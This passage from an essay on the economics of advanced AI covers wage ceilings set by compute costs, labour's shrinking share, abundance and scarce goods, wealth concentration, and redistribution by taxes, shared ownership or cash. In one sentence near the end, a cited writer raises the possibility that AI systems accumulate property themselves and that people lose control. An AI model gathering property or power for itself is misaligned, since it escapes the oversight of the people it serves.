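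The ceiling applies only to work that AI can do without help, and only if there are enough chips to do it. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the strongest models, or billions on efficient open ones. The world has more than 3 billion workers. Where work needs the strongest models, chips could stay scarce enough to protect many wages for some years in the way Smith describes. That protection is weaker wherever efficient open models are good enough.

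A shortage of chips could make wages fall and then recover. Korinek and Suh consider a batch of tasks that AI suddenly learns to do before there is enough compute to do them all. People and chips then both do these tasks, and each additional chip lowers wages. Once chips have taken over the whole batch, additional chips raise wages, because people now do only work that AI can't. During the shortage, chip owners can earn very high returns.

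### Restrepo's economy without scarce workers

The economist Pascual Restrepo worked out what happens when AI can do all work and compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand if output is to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Producing energy and food, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science are likely examples. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include hospitality, crafts, design and perhaps academic economics. (Restrepo has advised Anthropic as a member of its Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

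In this model, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people produced food, a fixed number of farmers would limit growth in the rest of the economy, and food would become so expensive that using compute to grow it would be profitable. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which suggests that people and AI should specialise but does not always require complete specialisation. AI would be like a very large country trading with a very small one. The large country can end up making both goods, and its costs then set the prices at which the small country sells.

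People can keep working alongside AI in bottleneck jobs, but they become one more source of something that compute also provides. Before, output depended on compute and people in combination, so more of one made the other more valuable. Now their contributions simply add up:

output = A × (compute + compute that workers replace) + supplementary work

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute produces, and it settles at a constant level. A worker in a bottleneck job earns A times the compute needed to do the same work, which is the ceiling from the last example with A as the price of compute. The best job for each person is the one that would take the most compute to copy.

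Supplementary work can stay human, but the wage ceiling still applies. People who do this work earn less than it would cost to copy it, because otherwise someone would automate it. The jobs stay human because so many people can do them that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

Labour's share then goes to zero even though wages don't fall. Suppose machines start with 1 percent of the useful computing capacity of all human workers, and their capacity doubles every seven months. If compute and labour are the only inputs, labour's share would be at most 99 percent at the start, 46 percent after four years and 0.7 percent after eight. Output would then be about 134 times as large, but a worker whose pay equalled the ceiling would earn the same as before. Most of the income would go to the owners of compute.

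Wages could still rise if AI also did research. In Restrepo's extended model, new technology makes people and compute more productive by the same proportion. With returns to research of 0.32 and compute growing 30 percent a year, technology and wages would grow almost 10 percent a year and output almost 40 percent, but labour's share of income would still go to zero.

### Would the average worker gain?

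Restrepo also argues that average wages would be higher than before AGI (AI that can do everything people can). If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked the old way, they would produce as much as they did before AGI. If they produced less than that in the AI economy, total output would rise when they left, but in an efficient market, moving workers can't raise output. So they must produce at least as much in the AI economy, and competition makes their wages reflect what they produce.

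Restrepo's result applies to workers as a group, so many individuals could still lose. It also compares the new economy with one that had no AI or computers at all, so it can hold even when wages fall far below their peak. For example, in the table based on Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is 1 before machines can do anything, rises to a peak, and then falls by almost four-fifths, back to 1, when machines can do everything.

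Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise a similar objection in *Discussion*, their comment on the paper. They doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. The three economists also worry that the owners of AI would gain so much political power that workers might no longer receive the value of what they produce.

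The zone without AI also needs tools, land and energy. Trammell and Korinek show how investment in robots could leave people with fewer tools. Investors can put their money into robots that work alone or into equipment that people use. If robots become ten times as productive and nothing else changes, investors switch from equipment to robots until both earn the same return. If equipment has an exponent of 0.4 in the production function, wages fall 78 percent. To prevent any fall, people's productivity would have to grow at least two-thirds as fast as the robots'.

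Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if anything besides labour and compute is scarce, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, though this would do little for a worker who owns no land.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48 percent between 1994 and 2004 to 8 percent between 2008 and 2013. The paper cites an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision systems at many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of those systems halved every year. Prices for language models have fallen much faster. A price falling by a factor of 13 a year drops as far in about five and a half years as one that halves every year does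 in 20.

If computing power grows slowly, workers have more time to adjust. Restrepo finds that when a lack of compute delays automation, total wages rise smoothly, although pay falls temporarily in particular jobs. When compute is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, each breakthrough can suddenly reduce some workers' pay. A worker's pay always falls when AI learns the last task their skills are good for. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and AI's abilities to limit that of others.

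### Wages too low to live on

Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to survive, at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People could still live on investments, government payments or charity, so he isn't predicting mass starvation. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil later argued in *Life after work* (2025) that most people would probably be much better off even as their wages collapsed.

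In the short run, wages could fall if AI workers multiply faster than the buildings and equipment they work with. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, but doubling the US railway network would take far longer. Under the textbook production function, multiplying the workforce by ten without adding buildings or equipment would cut wages by 60 percent. Wages would recover as the economy built more of both, and better technology could raise them sooner. Barnett thinks wages could stay stable or rise for many years after AGI.

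In the long run, the danger to wages comes from land, energy and other resources that investment can't increase. If land earns a constant 5 percent of income, multiplying workers and capital by a thousand lowers wages by only 29 percent, and a 41 percent improvement in technology would make up for it. If land earns 20 percent, wages fall by 75 percent. Barnett expects technology to improve fast enough to offset this until it approaches its physical limits. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply output by 10^129 in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

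That is a good reason to expect wages to stop rising eventually, but it doesn't help predict wages over the next 20 years. Barnett's one-in-three estimate would be right only if a shortage of equipment lasted, or if land and energy became scarce much sooner than we would expect from their small share of income.

Korinek and Suh find that a fixed resource could hold down wages within decades. When they give it a 10 percent share of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though machines take over tasks no faster than in the past. This simulation leaves out all technological progress except automation. Korinek and Suh also show that automated research could make wages grow again after a collapse, but they don't include both automated research and the fixed resource in one model.

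Horses, the usual cautionary example, kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their population collapsed after motor vehicles arrived because people had better uses for city land and for the time it took to look after horses. According to Trammell and Korinek, inflation-adjusted spending on horses has nevertheless fluctuated without approaching zero. Breeders could raise fewer horses when demand fell, which supported the value of the rest. If demand for labour fell and the number of people stayed the same, more of the adjustment would have to come through wages.

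Smith argues that comparative advantage protects people only if the scarce resource is one that AI needs and people don't, such as chips. If energy were the only limit on AI, its owners could bid up the price until people couldn't afford fuel or food. Similarly, farming companies in the Colorado River basin use most of the water, and households sometimes run short.

Smith thinks this outcome is avoidable because chips are hard to make for reasons unrelated to energy. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

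Wages would also be more likely to rise if machines were even slightly imperfect substitutes for people. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, 5 percent of income goes to land and all technological progress goes into machines. Wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. If land's share is 20 percent, the elasticity must be below 5. A lasting preference for having people do some work could therefore be enough to keep wages rising, even if machines could do all the work.

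### Would people pay for work by people?

Alex Imas thinks this preference could support a large part of the economy. In *What will be scarce?*, he predicts that workers will move into a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for the fact that a person did the work. Examples include a café with a human barista, a live performance and handmade pottery. A similar shift happened in farming, which employed about 40 percent of Americans around 1900. As food became cheap, people spent more on other things, and workers moved to factories and offices.

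In experiments reported by Fortune (2026), Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't buy it. In Imas's later work with Graelin Mandel, the premium was much smaller if AI had helped to make the product.

Customers' willingness to pay double for human work wouldn't protect wages for long. If AI can do an hour of work for $1, a person could then earn at most $2 for it. To earn $30 an hour, the person would need customers to pay thirty times the AI price, and that multiple grows as AI gets cheaper. The original experiment also measured the value of exclusivity, which a company could create by making only a few copies of a machine-made product.

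Some services have no such ceiling because a human provider is essential to them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, the arts and religion. Restrepo is more sceptical and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. In medicine and therapy, people could eventually care more about quality than about being treated by a person.

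Imas's evidence from history has the same gap. An economics paper he cites attributes more than 75 percent of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices, according to JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI*. That shows people want different things as they get richer, but they bought those things from other people largely because machines couldn't provide them. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it did so in the past because people were the bottleneck.

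In a June 2026 interview with Imas, now director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, Patel raised another problem. People would spend some of their income on one another's services, but the rest would go to a machine economy that wouldn't buy services from human workers such as baristas. He suggested that the human part of the economy would therefore keep shrinking.

Money spent on machine-made goods can still reach workers. As long as people own the machines, the profits are income that the owners can spend on human services such as concerts and care. Workers receive none of the profits that owners reinvest in more machines or spend on machine-made goods. Labour's share of income could therefore stay large, but only if spending on human work grew as fast as other spending.

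Keeping the labour share at 60 percent would be hard. If the economy invests 25 percent of its output in machines, consumers get the other 75 percent, and they would have to spend 80 percent of their budgets on human labour. If investment took half of output, the labour share couldn't exceed 50 percent even if consumers spent everything on human labour.

Keeping wages from falling is much easier than preserving labour's share of income. After ten years of 30 percent growth, the same number of workers could earn as much as before if consumers spent about 6 percent of their budgets on human labour. Imas's argument is therefore much more convincing for wages than for the labour share, at least if growth is fast. It also depends on whether displaced workers can do the jobs that customers want a person to do. Imas stresses that economists don't have the data to say how demand for such services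 will grow as people get richer.

Governments could also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as judge or priest "nostalgic" if society keeps them human after machines could do them. They also model a government that only wants wages to grow as fast as possible. In the simulation where machines can do everything after 20 years, this government lets automation run freely for 14 years and then slows it down. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually loses almost all of the output it could have had. Slowing automation would be a wasteful way to support people if the extra output could reach them by other means.

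## What would become abundant, what would stay scarce, and who could buy it

Whether people who have lost their wages could get the extra output depends on how cheap goods become and who has the income to buy them. Superabundance means that most goods and services cost very little relative to people's incomes.

AI could make goods much cheaper because labour accounts for most of their cost. Of every $100 that Americans spend, about $60 goes to workers, perhaps $5 to owners of land and other natural resources, and $35 to owners of machines and buildings. If machine labour cuts the cost of labour by 90 percent, the same goods cost $46. But workers also made the machines and buildings, so those get cheaper too. If their price falls in step with everything else, the goods end up costing about $17. If labour were free, the goods would cost about $8, and the cost of natural resources would keep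 the price from falling further.

This assumes investors accept the same return as before. If fast growth doubled the yearly cost of using a machine relative to its price, the $17 would become $37.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson argues that if AI can do everything, then everyone can have everything, and it may not matter who owns the robots. His premise implies that the economy could produce enough for everyone, but not that everyone would receive it.

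In their 2022 book *Superabundance*, Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley measure abundance by how long a person has to work to buy something, which is its price divided by the hourly wage. The economist Diane Coyle writes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that an hour of good reading light took three hours of work to buy in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second in the late twentieth.

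Measuring prices in working time works well as long as people live on their wages. Suppose a $3 loaf costs someone on $30 an hour six minutes of work. If AI cuts the price to 30 cents and the wage to $1, the loaf costs 18 minutes, so bread has become less abundant for that worker despite the lower price. The working time is infinite for someone with no job and meaningless for someone who lives on dividends, who simply gains from the cheaper loaf. Once people no longer earn by working, prices have to be compared with income from every source.

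Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income", in which AI and robots produce so much that everyone lives well and work is optional. Suppose that means $100,000 a year, at today's prices, for each of about 340 million Americans. The payments would total $34 trillion a year, slightly more than the US economy now produces. If the government could collect 10 percent of output to pay for them, the economy would have to be almost 11 times its present size. That would take nine years at 30 percent growth and about 120 years at 2 percent.

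So Musk's claim assumes both explosive growth and somebody to make the payments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that in a world that rich, a very small tax would cover the payments, provided that people stay in control and can enforce it. Without any redistribution, people with neither wages nor capital would starve even if prices kept falling.

### What limits each kind of good

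Cheap labour helps most with goods that need little else.

| Kind of good | What limits supply | Likely effect of cheap machine labour |
|---|---|---|
| Software, advice, recorded entertainment | Computing | Price close to zero for anything easy to copy |
| Manufactured goods and buildings | Machines, materials, energy | Price falls a long way |
| Energy | Power stations, sites, grid connections | Price may rise during a boom and fall later |
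| Land, beaches, historical objects | Fixed supply | Price rises with the incomes of the people who want them |
| Status goods | Only a few people can have them | Price rises with the incomes of the richest |
| Work that the law reserves for people | Permission | Price stays high until the law changes |

Energy is between abundant and scarce because investment can increase its supply, but only slowly. The number of chips and robots could grow faster, putting their owners in competition with households for power.

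No amount of production can make status goods abundant. If a hundred people want the ten best seats in a theatre and all become ten times richer, they can all bid ten times as much, and the same ten people get the seats. Thompson thinks people judge their lives mostly by comparison with others, so he expects many to feel poor in a world of plenty.

Legal limits may be the least durable. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, thinks that licensing could slow things down for a while, but that some country will eventually let machines do any job they do better. He takes fixed supply more seriously, and his list of possible permanent limits on growth includes natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, uncrowded roads and flight paths, parts of government, and the human touch. He gives about a one in three chance that one of these permanently keeps GDP growth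 below ten times its present rate.

### One household's budget

The budget below is for an imaginary household that rents its home and spends $80,000 a year. The price changes are illustrations, chosen to match the limits above.

| Item | Cost now | Price change | Cost later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, phone, entertainment, professional advice | $6,000 | −90% | $600 |
| Car, appliances, clothes, furniture | $18,000 | −70% | $5,400 |
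| Medicines, tests, medical advice | $6,000 | −70% | $1,800 |
| Groceries | $8,000 | −60% | $3,200 |
| The building it lives in, and repairs | $12,000 | −60% | $4,800 |
| Energy | $4,000 | none | $4,000 |
| The land under the building | $12,000 | +100% | $24,000 |
| Child care, restaurants, live events | $14,000 | +50% | $21,000 |
| **Total** | **$80,000** | **−19%** | **$64,800** |

Items that made up more than 60 percent of the household's budget are now about two-thirds cheaper, but its total costs fall by only 19 percent. Land and human services now take up almost 70 percent of its spending. If its income falls by more than 19 percent, it can no longer afford its old way of life. For a household that owned its land outright, costs would fall by 40 percent.

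The medical line also depends on the law. If only a doctor may prescribe, a household that gets free advice from an AI still has to pay for the appointment. The last line assumes that carers and waiters earn more than they do today. If displaced workers crowded into those jobs, the services would get cheaper, but the people providing them would earn less.

Land matters most, and its price could rise or fall. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a widely discussed essay from December 2025, Trammell and Patel doubt that ordinary homes will gain value. Most of a home's price comes from the building or from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less. The price of a median US house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If the household's land halved in price instead of doubling, its total costs would fall by 41 percent.

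### How GDP can miss abundance

The household's spending shifts towards the items that improve least. Those items then count for more in real GDP growth, because statisticians weight the growth in each good's quantity by its share of spending. Trammell uses this to show that a technology can make people better off while lowering GDP growth.

In his example, an economy makes only food, and both food output and GDP grow 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Performances grow 1 percent a year, while food output keeps growing 5 percent. Once people spend 20 percent of their money on quartets, GDP growth is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 percent. As food becomes plentiful and people want more music, the share they spend on quartets rises to 80 percent and GDP growth falls to 1.8 percent. The economy looks sluggish, even though everyone has as much food as they would have had anyway,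 and music besides.

If the quartets then disappeared, GDP would fall further. It would end up lower than if nobody had ever invented them, although people would have the same food in both cases.

Trammell's problem arises whenever people spend their money differently as they get richer. It would remain even if GDP counted free apps and housework, which economists could in principle include by asking people what those things are worth to them. GDP is still a good guide to which of two countries is better off today, since both can buy the same kinds of goods, but it is a much worse guide to which of two possible futures is better, because the futures may contain different goods.

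The example works only if new goods improve more slowly than old ones, but some, such as computer chips, have improved much faster. Trammell gives two reasons why slow improvement might still be common. More kinds of goods mean fewer researchers working on each, and producers take time to learn how to make something new in quantity.

Rapid abundance might therefore appear as modest GDP growth. Robots could make every existing product nearly free while people spent their incomes on newer things that were still scarce. MacAskill and his partners could then lose their bet on 15 percent growth. Conversely, if scarce human services were holding GDP growth down, a ban on paid human work would make measured growth explode and leave people worse off.

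Trammell still considers enormous GDP growth a natural central case if machines can do everything, since they might copy themselves at least as fast as octopuses, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. But he is so unsure how spending would shift that he gives only even odds that growth will ever exceed ten times its present rate, which makes his median estimate for peak growth roughly 30 percent a year.

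### Taking the gains as free time

An economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report expected GDP to lag behind productivity because people may choose to work less. If productivity rises 30 percent in a year and everyone cuts their hours by 23 percent, output stays the same. Even if only a third of each year's productivity gain reached wages, a 21-year-old's pay would almost quadruple by 35, and the reviewer saw no reason why that person couldn't retire then. The reviewer put the chance of explosive growth at about 20 percent for productivity and about zero for output.

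Davidson replied that shorter hours would hardly matter if robots did the work. The reviewer accepted this but thought that people might also stop wanting more robots, and asked how many robot servants one family could use. Davidson answered that raising the whole world to the average American income would multiply output by six, and the reviewer agreed that this could keep demand growing for a long time. The reviewer also agreed that people may always want better health, so an economy might go on building machines for medical research long after families had enough robot servants. Given these concessions, a zero chance of explosive growth in output looks too low, at least for a burst that lasts several years.

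### Who would buy the output?

Poor people's unmet wants create demand only if poor people have money. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' equipment and spend all their wages on both. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over both jobs, the workers have nothing to spend, and total demand falls to the owners' 200 items, even though the machines could produce 10,000.

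Imas then puts numbers on the idea. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. Labour's share of income starts at 60 percent, so the average is 62 cents. There is also $38 of spending that doesn't depend on income. Output is the level at which spending buys everything produced:

38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

Suppose AI cuts the labour share to 5 percent. The average falls to 23.5 cents, while lower prices raise the fixed spending only to $40, because people have enough of most things:

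40 / (1 − 0.235) = 52

Output falls by almost half, although the economy could produce far more than before.

The calculation's weakness is that it treats the owners' savings as if they vanish. If the owners invested the money, it would pay for machines and buildings, which also count as output. In a version with investment, Imas finds that keeping output at 100 would require investing more than half of it, up from 15 percent, and he calls that unrealistic. But by the earlier estimate based on US manufacturing, an economy of self-copying robots would have to reinvest 73 percent of its output to grow 30 percent a year. Whether owners build machines or leave them idle depends on what they expect a new machine to earn, so the same concentration of income could accompany a slump or explosive growth.

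Imas thinks shrinking output is unlikely. Owners would have to want nothing new and see nothing worth investing in, and governments would have to do nothing about it. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a podcast interview with Imas and Trammell, Imas recalls that Trammell complained the essay rested on very implausible conditions, and that he replied this was its point. But he does expect weak demand to keep growth below what the technology would allow.

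Falling wages could also slowly shrink the economy by reducing saving. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save for retirement out of their wages, and those savings fund the country's capital. Automation raises national income by 7.8 percent at first. Then wages fall, the young save less, and income ends up 4.2 percent below where it started, with 65 percent less capital. With a higher saving rate, automation leaves people permanently better off. Each step in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments a long time to respond.

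A milder case worries the podcast's speakers more. Suppose AI does a $100,000 job for $95,000. The worker loses $100,000, but the economy saves only $5,000, so there is almost nothing extra to compensate anyone with. US telephone companies took about 20 years to automate their operators' jobs, and many operators moved into worse-paid work, but this never became a national emergency. The speakers think this stage is unlikely to last long with AI, because a system that could replace every software engineer could probably do many other office jobs, and its price would keep falling.

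Coyle asks what the extra productivity would be for, arguing that growth comes from problems people still want solved and that a technology stops contributing once it has completely solved one. Printing replaced scribes who took about two years to copy a manuscript, and within 50 years presses were producing millions of books a year. Yet printing is now only 0.5 percent of UK GDP, and electricity generation about 2 percent. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) similarly expects that another doubling of farm productivity would barely affect GDP.

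These are cases of the Baumol effect. Growth could still be fast, because AI might also produce new goods that people want, and owners might keep investing even if no one else benefits.

### Who would own the machines?

In the past, diminishing returns to capital limited inequality, because owners who built more machines lowered their own returns and raised wages. Trammell and Patel argue that this correction would stop working once machines no longer needed workers. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless wars or taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think his claim was wrong about the past but will probably hold once the economy is fully automated.

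The argument starts from how unequally people own things now. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent own no shares. If all income came from capital, incomes would become at least as unequal as wealth, and probably more so, because poorer people's wealth is mostly in their homes. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

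The gap would then widen if rich people saved more or earned higher returns. At a return of 50 percent a year, a family that reinvests 80 percent of its income grows its wealth by 40 percent a year, and one that reinvests half grows it by 25 percent. If they start with equal wealth, the first is almost ten times as rich as the second after 20 years. Small investors may also miss the best returns, because most people can't buy into private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. Poor countries would suffer too, because their main advantage, cheap labour, would no longer attract investment.

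The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labour's share could fall a long way without reaching zero. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, the share reaches zero only if capital keeps multiplying forever, and investors will keep adding machines only while new ones earn enough. If machines lose 30 percent of their value each year and savers want a 3 percent return after that loss, a new machine has to earn more than 33 percent a year, however many already exist.

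That condition is hard to meet for centuries, but an explosively growing economy would meet it for a while. With Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 machine workers, capital earns over 130 percent a year. Albrecht's objection therefore mostly concerns how long such growth could last, and labour's share could become very small in the meantime.

Mowshowitz attacks Trammell and Patel's unstated assumptions that people will still own the machines, that AI systems won't accumulate property themselves, and that courts will protect human fortunes of any size. If those assumptions fail, the distribution of wealth among humans is a minor problem. Even if they hold, he doesn't mind inequality as such, and would happily live on a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies. He does accept that great wealth can turn into political power. This seems the strongest reason to care about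 inequality, because people who depend on redistribution need enough power to keep it going.

### Taxes, shares and cash

A capital tax is usually paired with a cash payment, which distributes the money the tax raises. Shared ownership can replace both, because each person receives income directly from a stake in companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares these policies and several others.

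| Policy | What it needs to begin | What it needs to keep working | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Tax revenue | A government that keeps paying, and payments that rise with output | Whoever holds power can stop them |
| Shared ownership | A large stake in companies, and a ban on selling individual shares of it | Stakes in the new companies that grow fastest | Slow to pay out, and may hold the wrong companies |
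| Taxes on capital | A way to value capital and find its owners | International agreement | Investors move or save less |

Cash support would be the quickest to start, because a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes to a guaranteed floor, could protect people from the day it became law. Trials of basic income have generally found only small reductions in work, but no country has adopted a permanent scheme. A fixed payment would also soon become trivial relative to output. After ten years of 30 percent growth, a payment that began at a tenth of output per person would be worth less than 1 percent of it.

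Shared ownership would give people property rather than a promise of income. Imas favours a national fund that pays dividends to every citizen, as Alaska's oil fund does, and says nobody should be able to sell their stake, because some people would lose it to bad luck or fraud and have no income at all. Buying a tenth of the US capital stock would have cost about $7 trillion in 2019, or a third of that year's GDP. If the fund paid out all its income and all the growth came from new companies, its share would fall from 10 percent to 0.7 percent after ten years of 30 percent growth. To maintain its share, it would have to reinvest much of its income and buy into private start-ups.

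Capital taxes get harder to collect as growth speeds up. Suppose one of two equal countries raises its capital tax and investors put all their new money into the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country takes around a decade to have twice as much capital as the other. At 30 percent, it takes about a year and a half. Trammell and Patel therefore want a worldwide tax, with higher rates on larger fortunes. They admit that countries would be tempted to stay out, because the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest.

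A worldwide agreement wouldn't stop people from saving less when returns are taxed. Albrecht points out that while production still needs workers, less saving lowers their wages. Suppose savers insist on 5 percent after tax and a new tax takes half of all returns. Machines then have to earn 10 percent before tax, so the economy keeps fewer of them. Under the textbook production function, with capital's exponent at 0.4 and 5 percent depreciation, wages eventually fall 24 percent. Even if workers received all the tax revenue, they would be about 7 percent worse off than without the tax. After full automation, wages would be too small for this loss to matter much, but less saving would permanently lower growth.

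Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of income. If that figure holds for the United States, taxing away all of that income would fund payments of about $4,700 a year to each American now, and ten times as much if the economy grew tenfold and the share stayed the same. A steady tax on consumption doesn't discourage investment, but it would miss most of the economy's output if machines used that output to build more machines. Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI usage to raise less and less, because software gets cheap while chips and robots stay scarce. They prefer shared ownership, or cash payments that are funded by a capital tax and rise with capital income.

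The podcast's speakers disagree about how safe each policy would be. People who live on government payments could lose them after an election, while shareholders have property rights. But a government could also confiscate a fund, and people who no longer work couldn't strike to prevent it.
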